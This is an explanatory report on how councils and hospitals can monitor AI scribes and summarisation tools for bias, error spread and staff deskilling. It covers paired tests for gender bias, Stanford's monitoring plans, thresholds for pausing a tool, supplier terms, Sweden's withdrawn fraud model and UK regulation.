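Four models summarised both versions of each portrait at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. The other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were released in 2024. Both versions of each portrait described health in the same words, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

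| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three differences were statistically significant for Gemma, and none were for Llama 3. Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "despite" more for women, often to say that a woman was managing despite her impairments. Llama 3 showed no significant difference for any word. BART and T5 showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma.

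In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of an otherwise identical woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. Gemma had therefore mostly omitted details from the women's summaries rather than added them to the men's.

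A reviewer reading the woman's summary might notice that the chest infection was missing and count it as an omission. But without a man's version to compare it with, the reviewer would have no reason to connect the omission with her sex. Many of the differences were not errors. For example, "requires assistance" is a reasonable description of someone who cannot wash alone.

The difference was also small. Gemma's summaries contained an average of 3.9 words about physical health for women and 4.1 for men, or one extra word in every five or six summaries about men. A reviewer who read 50 summaries about women and 50 about men would expect to see "unable" about four times for the women and five times for the men. The reviewer would probably not notice that difference, and in ordinary records it might arise because the men were more disabled.

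Rickman did not test whether social workers would give women less care after reading these summaries, although this is a reasonable worry when councils allocate care by need. The portraits were also much shorter than a full case file. Llama 3 had prepared the portraits, so their style may have contributed to its good result. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised text based on Wikipedia.

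### Tests on newer models

Gemma and Llama 3 are now old, and tests on newer models have had mixed results. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on records from a Boston hospital. The cases in each pair differed in the patient's gender and first name, and the models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale.

The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it did the man. Gemini-3-Flash leaned the same way, but less strongly. Nemotron changed its ratings most but was slightly more likely to rate the man as less urgent, so how often a model's ratings change is a poor guide to who is harmed by the changes.

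When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, Gemini's rate of changed ratings fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it rated an unaltered case twice. Removing these details might suit a triage tool, but a social worker can't assess an older person's care needs without knowing their age.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), by the same researchers, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases in which only the patient's race and sex varied, and found no bias. In the main study, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids was weaker because a smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and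 settings mattered far more than race or sex. Depending on that choice, the same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so both results may be right. Neither tested summaries of care records, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can appear in a model's free text even when its final answer stays the same. A council would still have to test the text its own scribe writes.

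### Errors that spread through a record

Suppose a mother tells her social worker, "Some mornings I can't wake up because of my tablets." An AI scribe writes, "Mother reports tiredness." Three months later, another tool summarises the file for a review and repeats that she gets tired. After a year, a new social worker reads the review and writes in an assessment that there are no known concerns about her medication. The council relies on that assessment when it decides whether her toddler can stay overnight.

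Only the first note was wrong when compared with its source. The review accurately summarised the note, and the assessment accurately reported that the file contained no concerns. A reviewer who checked the review or the assessment against the file would have passed it.

Copied errors can accumulate even when the error rate is stable. If 40 errors enter the council's files each month and staff copy a quarter of them into a later document, a year's errors will produce 120 more false statements. In the monthly audit, 2% of notes would still contain an error.

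Most of the evidence that wording spreads and affects care comes from records written by people. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* explains that staff can copy terms such as "non-compliant" from one note to the next, where colleagues in other teams read them. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites research in which the term "substance abuser" provoked more negative attitudes than "substance use disorder" and made appropriate treatment less likely. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that an AI scribe's errors could also reach the risk scores that hospitals calculate from their records. This is plausible, but the warning gives no measure of how often it happens.

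### Skills that fade while the tool works

Routine monitoring measures how well staff work with a tool. If they are getting worse at working without it, this may go unnoticed until the tool fails or they have to catch one of its mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 for a trial in which the examination date determined whether doctors used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the launch and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, or a cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the launch and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.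 The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Several other explanations are possible. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the launch, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

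The patients differed too, but not always in a way that explains the fall. Women made up 62% of patients before the launch and 55% afterwards. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate.

The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the rate had fallen in several centres and among most of the doctors. But each doctor performed an average of only 42 of these examinations before the launch and 34 after it. Detecting a fall of this size in one doctor would require about 820 examinations in each period.

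A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The difference could be due to chance, although the confidence interval also includes a fall to about 23%. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rise from the first period to the last almost disappeared.

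The two trials measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might therefore be temporary. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming, which seems right.

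### Patients' stories and the work of writing

Colonoscopy depends on a visual skill, whereas an AI scribe might weaken the reasoning that people do while writing a note. Seuren, Williams and Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh raised this concern in *Beyond productivity* (2026), a review of 27 articles on scribes. They also raised the risk that AI summaries lose patients' own accounts of their illness. A summary could list a patient's drugs correctly but leave out why she is afraid to take them.

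According to the review, a scribe that only listens can't record gestures or facial expressions, and long silences don't appear in the transcript. One study in the review found that sounds such as "um" and "hmm" carry information about uncertainty, and that transcription software often drops them or gets them wrong.

The review also raises concerns that patients may be less willing to talk about domestic abuse or drug use when software is recording them, and that junior clinicians may get less practice at reasoning. It mentions clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit, but Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes these reports as anecdotal. Only 13 of the 27 articles reviewed were empirical, and the reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and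 opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved* likewise describes lost narrative and weaker reasoning as hypotheses to test, not established harms.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that he wasn't very worried about losing the ability to check a note. But he said that typing notes used to remind him, in mid-sentence, of questions he had forgotten to ask. If a scribe removes that reminder, the doctor may never ask the question. Comparing the note with the recording won't reveal the omission, because the question is missing from both.

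### A stable average and a worsening minority

In this invented example, the council's scribe gets slightly better for most clients and much worse for those who switch between languages.

| | Meetings a month | Drafts with an error in January | Drafts with an error in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who switch languages | 100 | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| All other clients | 1,900 | 95 (5%) | 76 (4%) |
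| **Everyone** | **2,000** | **105 (5.3%)** | **106 (5.3%)** |

The overall rate has hardly changed, so no control chart would signal a problem. A random sample of 100 drafts would include about five from the smaller group, far too few to show the change in that group.

There is some evidence that AI tools work less well for some groups of people. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no difference in summary quality by patients' age, background or education, but worse summaries for patients who switched languages during the consultation. An earlier study cited in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* found that speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers.

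Even comparing broad groups can miss the people who are worst off. Young and Matthews cite an audit of commercial software that classified faces by gender. The software's error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter-skinned with darker-skinned people, would have shown a smaller gap.

The organisation can make these comparisons only if it records who belongs to the group. Many case systems have a field for ethnicity, but few are likely to have one for switching languages. If the council recorded this for only 40 of the 100 clients, it would find about 12 of their 30 errors in June. The other 18 would count towards "all other clients" and raise that group's rate from 4% to 4.8%. Staff might also record it only when communication had gone badly, so the 40 would not be typical. When reviewers check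 recordings, they could instead mark the languages they hear, which takes little time. They should not guess a client's ethnicity or disability from a voice.

### Tools that nobody knows about

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63% of the GPs who used a scribe said they routinely asked patients for consent. The other 37% may have asked sometimes, but some of their patients probably never learned that software had drafted their notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* raises a similar problem in emergency departments, where patients may get little explanation or be too ill to consent. Patients who don't know that a scribe was used can still notice a mistake, but they have no reason to suspect that the scribe caused it.

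Colleagues may not know either, since an AI-drafted note carries only the social worker's name.

Hidden use can also distort a comparison between scribe notes and notes that social workers write alone. Suppose 10% of notes written alone contain an error, compared with 20% of scribe notes. If three in ten of the notes recorded as written alone actually came from a scribe, that group's error rate would appear to be 13%, and the measured gap would shrink from ten percentage points to seven.

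Case software could label AI-drafted text and keep the label when staff copy it. This would not reveal an AI scribe that someone uses on a personal phone. An anonymous staff survey might, especially if the council promised to use the answers only to improve monitoring.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A paired test, such as Rickman's, gives a tool two versions of a case that differ in one attribute. If the answers differ, the change in the attribute caused the difference, unless the answer changed by chance. The pain study by Young and Matthews cites research in which an AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of cases when given the same prompt again. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that a paired test also can't show why the model responded to the attribute.

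Before testers look for bias, they need to measure how often a tool's output changes when they run the same case twice. Suppose a council tests a tool that rates the urgency of referrals. The rating changes in 45 of 500 referrals when staff run them twice unaltered, and in 60 when they swap the client's sex. Most of the 60 changes are probably noise. But if the female version gets the less urgent rating in 42 of them and the male version in 18, that is strong evidence of bias. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

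Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. They also recommend testing each configuration an organisation uses, because a different setting can change the results more than the patient's identity does.

The computing costs little and Rickman's code is public, but someone has to check that each altered record still makes sense. A council that rents a scribe also needs the supplier to let it submit altered transcripts. The method does not suit every attribute. Rickman had to leave out domestic violence, where a model's choice of words may matter most. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a transcript also doesn't test how well the scribe understands an accent. To test that, the council would need actors to record the same script in different accents.

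### Comparing whole sets of outputs

A council can also compare its summaries of women with its summaries of men without altering any records. Differences between men's and women's needs make a direct comparison misleading, so *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compares how the wording shifts between each source and its summary. If "unable" appears in 12% of transcripts for both men and women, but in 10% of men's summaries and 7% of women's, the scribe is probably softening the women's descriptions. The study also generates several summaries of the same life story, with and without the person's demographic details, to see how those details change the summaries.

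An analyst can do this with ordinary software, but it takes a lot of text. Detecting a gap as large as Gemma's for "unable" would take about 1,800 summaries for each sex, or nearly two months of the council's summaries if half its clients are women. Testing many words also produces false alarms, about 50 for every 1,000 words tested at the usual 5% level. Stricter thresholds remove most of these but can hide real problems. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet even one summary that calls a woman's decisions unwise could affect how a social worker treats her.

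### Following records over months

Reviewers could measure how errors spread by comparing notes from six months ago with the recordings, then checking whether any errors they find reappear in later documents. Starting with old notes avoids an ethical problem, because reviewers who found an error in a new note could not leave it uncorrected to see whether it spread.

If 24 of 100 errors had reached a later document, the council could estimate that staff copy between 17% and 33% of such errors. Checking 100 files at two hours each would take 200 hours. The council would also have to keep recordings for at least six months, and some privacy policies forbid keeping them that long. Software can find exact copies quickly, but a person has to recognise that "tired in the mornings" came from a comment about tablets. Reviewers still can't be sure that the phrase changed a decision, but they could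 ask the social worker who made the decision, if that person still works there and remembers it.

### Working without the tool

The council could check skills using the Norwegian trial as a model. Each social worker could write one note a month unaided, and reviewers could compare it with the recording. Checking notes from 100 social workers at 45 minutes each would take 75 hours a month, as much time as the council's existing audit. Checking once a quarter would cut the time by two-thirds, but a decline in skills would take longer to detect.

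As in an outcome study, the council needs unaided notes from before the launch and from a group that has not started using the scribe. People may also take more care over a note they know someone will check. The exercise should include asking questions as well as writing, for example by having staff list what they still need to find out, so that it can detect the loss that Wachter describes.

### In-depth interviews and outside audits

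If a client doesn't mention her partner's violence because software is listening, her silence leaves no error in the record. An interviewer can ask her about it later, but should be independent of the team that manages her case and should ask what she held back and why before mentioning AI. Twenty interviews would take 100 hours, allowing one hour for each interview and four more to arrange and analyse it. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, these could not show how common a problem is. Interviewees also can't describe a harm they never noticed, such as a summary that made them sound more independent than they were.

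An outside auditor can test for harms that the organisation has overlooked or would prefer not to find. For example, researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer showed that an algorithm affecting millions of American patients underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. A hospital that checked only the algorithm's cost predictions could have missed the bias.

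Such an audit may take specialists weeks, and it requires access to records and the supplier's system. Its results apply only to the version and clients the auditor tested. Amsterdam's Smart Check showed a different bias once it scored real applicants, so a clean audit before launch does not remove the need for one afterwards.

### Human records have the same faults

People also write biased, incomplete and misleading records, and a tool may do better. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that clinicians already use stigmatising language more in notes about some groups than others. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes were more thorough than clinicians' notes, though slightly less accurate. A scribe that records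 more of what every client says could be most helpful to people whose accounts busy staff tend to cut short.

Rickman's test can't show whether the models were more biased than the social workers. If a social worker had played down a woman's needs in the original portrait, the male version would have contained the same bias, and a model that summarised both faithfully would pass. To compare people with the tool, a council could ask social workers to summarise the same portraits, with each person seeing only one version of a case.

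A biased model can affect every client, not just those seen by one social worker, but it is easier to test and replace than a person. Switching from Gemma to Llama 3 would have removed the measured differences from all the summaries at once, whereas training 100 social workers could not guarantee the same result.

A council could also ask a language model to flag stigmatising words in notes written by people or AI. The council would have to check that any replacement wording still made clear how much help the person needed. "Requires assistance" sounds kinder than "unable to wash", but it gives whoever allocates care less reason to send someone every morning.

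## Deciding to change, pause or withdraw a tool

Suppose the council's reviewers learn that the scribe makes errors in 30% of drafts about clients who switch languages. Those clients don't benefit from this finding until someone restricts the scribe, gets the supplier to fix it or switches it off. The council has to decide in advance who will act and which results require it.

Hospitals have often left open how to decide whether to change, pause or withdraw an AI tool. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a senior informatics doctor at a large American hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The hospital therefore settled on at least one check a year. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored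 AI tools after launch.

### Stanford's monitoring plans

Keyes and colleagues based Stanford Health Care's framework on a duty to act when a tool does not behave as intended. Each tool has a plan that sets out what staff measure, when they review it, who must respond to a change and how.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven tools that Stanford monitors in this way. Each tool runs a language model with a fixed instruction on many patients' records. The table shows four of the tools and includes one figure from *ChatEHR*, a Shah Lab project page last updated in August 2026.

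| Tool | Flags that staff agree with | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hospice screen | 81% | Staff refer 20% of the patients they confirm |
| Screen for joint care by surgeons and hospital doctors | 77.9% | The service sees 50% of confirmed patients |
| Surveillance for surgical infections | Target of 10% | Staff review 40% fewer charts |
| Transfers to a less intensive unit | No figure | About 1,700 transfers a year |

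An agreement rate of 10% is the target for the infection tool, but it would be a good reason to scrap the hospice screen. Stanford designed the infection tool to miss as few infections as possible and accepts that reviewers will read about nine unnecessary charts for each infection they find. The transfer tool has no agreement rate because Stanford launched it before it was consistently collecting clinicians' verdicts.

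For every 100 hospice-screen flags on which clinicians give a verdict, they agree with about 81 and refer about 16 patients. Referrals can be low even if the tool is right, because a clinician can agree that a patient may become suitable later, and families can decline. According to Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, clinicians choose from responses such as "Reach out to team" and "Not relevant", and Stanford adjusts or retires the tool if too many choose "Not relevant". Censinet, which sells risk-management software, doesn't say how many is too many.

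OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the framework, says that Stanford expanded the screening tool after reviewing its integrity, performance and impact. The tool goes through 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. Someone would also have to read a sample of the other charts to find patients the tool had missed, because the review's measures would not reveal them.

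*The artery disease model.* Stanford's predictive tool went live on 15 May 2025 (Tsering, 2025, *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*). It uses diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions to find primary care patients who may have undiagnosed narrowing of the arteries, usually in the legs. Staff ask these patients about symptoms and tell the doctor if they have any. The doctor can then refer the patient to a clinic, which compares blood pressure in the limbs.

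Patients can drop out at each step. If the model flags 200 people, 60 answer the questions, 30 of those have symptoms and doctors refer 6, then at most 6 people benefit, however accurate the model is. OwnYourAI says that some of Stanford's process measures fell short of their thresholds, and that a larger share of patients had a diagnostic work-up after Stanford changed the workflow. Retraining the model would not have helped if nobody was asking patients about their symptoms. OwnYourAI's summary is promotional and gives neither the thresholds nor the size of the improvement, so it is weak evidence that the change worked.

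OwnYourAI also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions about retraining or retirement, presumably relative to the performance Stanford expected. If so, a tool whose flags were expected to be correct 40% of the time would be reviewed if that figure fell below 30% or rose above 50%. An upper limit is sensible because an unexpectedly good result may mean that the tool is now being used on different patients, or that staff have stopped recording its mistakes.

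Stanford runs its labelled test cases on each new model. It also periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again, which can reveal that the system has stopped retrieving part of the record. In the talk, Keyes described a report for August 2025 that estimated how often three language models made claims the patient's record did not support. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had a much higher rate than the other two, so the team recommended replacing it.

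### Costs and conflicting definitions of success

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be too costly for organisations with few resources. Clinicians' time is especially expensive. Stanford reduces the cost by having clinicians record a verdict as part of their normal work, which yields much more feedback than inviting comments. Only about 5% of users gave feedback on its chat tool, which answers questions about a patient's record. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable "if it increases the cost of care by 20%".

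Keyes and colleagues also admit that priorities and definitions of success often conflict within an organisation. Shah and colleagues' estimates show how this could affect a decision to keep a tool:

- The hospice screen saves about 6,570 hours of chart review a year, or three full-time jobs. But Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit and little scope to earn money from the beds the screen frees.
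- The transfer tool saves only about $100,000 of labour a year. It brings in at least $2.4 million of extra revenue because the hospital can admit more seriously ill patients.

A finance director with money to monitor only one tool would probably keep the second, while a palliative care doctor might keep the first.

Some estimates of benefit also cannot show that a tool is failing. Shah and colleagues value the chat tool at about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves ten minutes. If each query saves only two, the value is about $440,000, but the estimate will stay at $2.2 million until somebody measures the time saved. The estimate would even rise if the tool got worse and doctors had to ask each question twice.

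### Setting limits before launch

People find it harder to accept bad news about a tool once they have bought it, trained staff to use it and announced the savings. If the council's limit is 10% and reviewers find errors in 13% of drafts, someone can argue that most of the errors were trivial. That argument can always be made to sound reasonable, because error rates depend heavily on the instructions used: in the census of three scribes, a change of instruction raised the share of faulty notes from 28% to nearly 97%. Writing down the limit and the definition of an error before launch makes it much harder to dismiss the result.

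*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* recommends that public agencies specify beforehand what would trigger retraining or suspension. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, which concerns AI in research, calls for a plan with metrics, a review frequency, a responsible person and triggers. IHI regards a fixed schedule, named metrics and thresholds as the minimum, even for organisations without automated dashboards.

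The main objection is that nobody knows a tool's usual error rate before launch, so the first limits may be badly wrong. The council could allow one revision after three months, with written reasons, but it should keep the limits on serious harm unchanged. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes an American health system whose committees reviewed tools on a set schedule after launch. The reviews led them to replace some tools with better versions and retire others.

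### A one-page plan for a small council

This invented council has 20 social workers who record 400 meetings a month. Tests before launch found a serious error in 5% of drafts.

| Check | How many and how often | Who | What triggers action | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reach the right file | All, daily, by software | IT officer | One in another family's file: pause | 2 |
| Recording, draft and filed note | 40 random meetings a month | Two senior social workers | 5 drafts with a serious error: investigate; 7: pause | 30 |
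| Interpreted meetings | 10 more a month | The same two | 3 drafts with a serious error: stop using the scribe with interpreters | 7.5 |
| Test recordings | The same 10 each week | IT officer | A clear change from launch: check 40 new drafts at once | 4 |
| Corrections, staff reports and complaints | All, weekly | Team manager | The same fault twice: search other files | 4 |
| Time with each family | All families, quarterly | Data analyst | No gain after two quarters: reconsider the contract | 1 |
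| Decision meeting | Monthly | Head of service and three others | Record the decision and who will carry it out | 4 |
| **Total** | | | | **52.5** |

A single serious error in the random sample cannot trigger a pause, because at the normal rate of 5%, reviewers would find at least one in 87% of months. They should correct the record each time, but immediate pauses are for faults that should never happen, such as sending a draft to the wrong family's file.

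The head of service, or a deputy when the head is away, needs the authority to pause the scribe on the day a fault is found. If a pause has to wait for the monthly meeting, a fault found the day after a meeting could continue for four weeks.

The plan takes a lot of staff time for a council this size. If each social worker saves 180 minutes a week on writing but spends 100 minutes checking drafts, the 20 workers save a total of about 116 hours a month. Monitoring takes up almost half of that. In a council with 100 social workers, the same sample sizes would take up about a tenth of the time saved. Small councils that use the same scribe could therefore share test recordings and pool their results, although each would still have to check that drafts reached its own files.

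The council could save 15 hours a month by checking 20 random drafts instead of 40, but it would detect problems more slowly. It should keep measuring contact with families, because the measurement takes an hour a month and is the only check on whether the scribe achieves its purpose.

### Weighing a false alarm against continued harm

The plan has two limits for the random sample because pausing the tool has disadvantages too. As with control-chart alarms, the chance of a false alarm depends on the limit. The table compares the two limits, assuming a one in 20 chance in any month that the serious error rate has jumped from 5% to 15%.

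| | 5 or more of 40 | 7 or more of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Chance of an alarm if the rate is 15% | 74% | 39% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 45% | 86% |

Suppose staff correct half of the serious errors in the scribe's drafts. That normally leaves 10 a month in the council's files, or 30 after the jump. Suppose also that social workers would leave 16 a month if they wrote all 400 notes themselves. Pausing the scribe for a month would then prevent 14 serious errors if the alarm is real and add 6 if it is false.

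Pausing after seven faulty drafts would prevent about 11 serious errors on average and take 116 hours of staff time, or about 10 hours per error. Pausing after five would prevent about three and take nearly 40 hours per error. It therefore makes sense to investigate after five, for example by checking another 40 drafts that week, and to pause after seven.

This depends on how much harm the errors do. If they include missed disclosures of abuse, 40 hours is a small loss, and the council should pause at five. It also depends on how accurate the handwritten notes were. If social workers left 36 serious errors a month without the scribe, a pause would make the records worse even if the alarm was real, and the council should get the scribe fixed while staff check its drafts more carefully.

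A narrower response may be better than either extreme. If the fault affects only interpreted meetings, staff can stop using the scribe in those and keep it elsewhere. For stronger responses, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) suggests pausing the tool first, then recalibrating it, then retiring it. Censinet's conditions for restarting a paused tool are evidence that the cause is gone, a successful silent run and approval from the responsible clinician. Before the head of service decides whether to restart the scribe, reviewers could do a silent run by checking 40 drafts that staff never see.

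The council also needs a plan for withdrawing the scribe. It should keep the original drafts and logs for as long as it may need them to trace errors, tell staff and affected families why it has stopped using the scribe, and give social workers time to write their own notes again. If managers have already filled the time the scribe saved with extra cases, the council may find it very hard to withdraw even a bad one.

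### What the supplier controls

A supplier can change a scribe's speech recognition, language model or instructions without telling the council. If it rents the language model from another company, it may not control when that model changes. The ten test recordings are the council's main protection against unannounced changes. They should be recordings of staged meetings, to protect clients' privacy, and each should have a list of facts that the draft must contain. Running them through the scribe several times before launch shows how much the drafts vary when nothing has changed. A large change in one week then suggests an update. The random sample is slower, and would take almost three months on average to show that the error rate had doubled to 10%.

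A fault is harder to find without version numbers. Suppose an update halfway through the month raises the serious error rate from 5% to 15%. Reviewers might find one faulty draft among 20 from the old version and three among 20 from the new one. If the drafts have no version numbers, reviewers see only four in 40, which is below the limit for an investigation. Comparing the versions would give them a reason to check more drafts from the new one, although a difference of one against three could easily be chance.

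The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a group that advises the UK government, wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* likewise recommends dividing monitoring duties explicitly when an organisation buys a tool. A council buying a scribe should ask for:

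- 30 days' notice of planned changes, and notice within a day of emergency fixes
- a version number on every draft
- a period in which it can run the old and new versions on the same recordings
- logs, original drafts and recordings that it can export, and a retention period long enough for its audits
- the right to test the scribe with altered transcripts and to bring in an outside auditor
- the right to pause without a penalty, and prompt warning of serious faults that other customers find.

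A large supplier may refuse these terms to a council with 20 users, but would find it harder to refuse a group of councils buying together. If the supplier will not provide version numbers or logs to anyone, the council should count that as a risk when choosing a product.

### Sweden's benefit fraud model

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine learning model in 2013 to select benefit claims for fraud investigations. The model gave each applicant a risk score, and a high enough score automatically started an investigation. The agency used it to check parents who claimed a benefit for time off work with a sick child.

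In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. The model was also poor at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency replied that the system fully complied with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to a benefit would receive it even if the model flagged them. It would not reveal how the model worked, saying people might use the details to avoid detection.

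Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model before the inspection ended. The authority closed the case in November 2025 because the risks had ceased. The agency told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. It did not say that it had stopped because of bias.

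The model had run for 11 years before the journalists published their findings, and the agency dropped it within about a year, which strongly suggests that outside scrutiny mattered. It is unclear whether the agency's own monitoring had missed the disparities or its managers had accepted them. Better statistics would help if the monitoring had missed them, but if managers had accepted them, only an obligation to act or publish would help.

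An organisation can find a disparity in its own tool without the public learning of it. In February 2024 the UK Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that selected benefit claims for investigation, and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a charity, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped using its welfare model after testing it in a pilot.

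A council could make outside scrutiny easier by publishing its limits, results and decisions each year. Publishing the scribe's error rate for interpreted meetings would not help anyone to manipulate the scribe's notes. The agency's worry about evasion is more reasonable for a fraud model, but the agency could still publish how often the model wrongly flags people in each group without explaining how the model calculates a score.

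### Duties and proposals in the UK

No single set of rules covers the monitoring of AI in British health and social care. In the written answer *NHS: Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament on 11 March that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring. They are expected to check how a tool performs in real use and to act if it does not work as intended. The government had not centrally assessed the support these organisations give clinicians, and its guidance was spread across regulatory frameworks, clinical safety standards and advice on particular products.

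In its guidance on scribes, NHS England tells adopters to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance covers the monitoring of imaging tools. It sets professional standards for radiology departments, not legal duties, and does not apply to social workers.

Most scribes fall outside medical device law. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, a product is not regulated as a medical device if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis may be treated differently. The MHRA still recommends that users of unregulated scribes consider what they need for safe deployment, which leaves much of the safety work to the buyer.

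The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

- New AI models would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation with evidence from real use.
- AI medical devices would need continuous monitoring throughout their working lives.
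- The public could search for safety information about a device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers, which HTN says would include fines.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to report performance more regularly and the government to provide a toolbox to help healthcare providers judge whether they are ready for AI. These proposals are for health care and are not yet binding. National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) promised a separate response from across government, which does not appear to have been published by early December. Even if the government accepts every proposal, rules on medical devices would be of little help with a note-taking scribe used in a council.

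The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, may produce more evidence on scribes. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), its interim chief executive said it had recently launched an investigation into scribes in hospitals, where the safety implications were "not fully understood". The investigation does not cover council social work.

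Councils do have general legal duties. UK data protection law requires them to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and equality law requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. A council that never checked whether its AI scribe made more errors for some groups than others could face a similar legal challenge.

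### The EU and the United States

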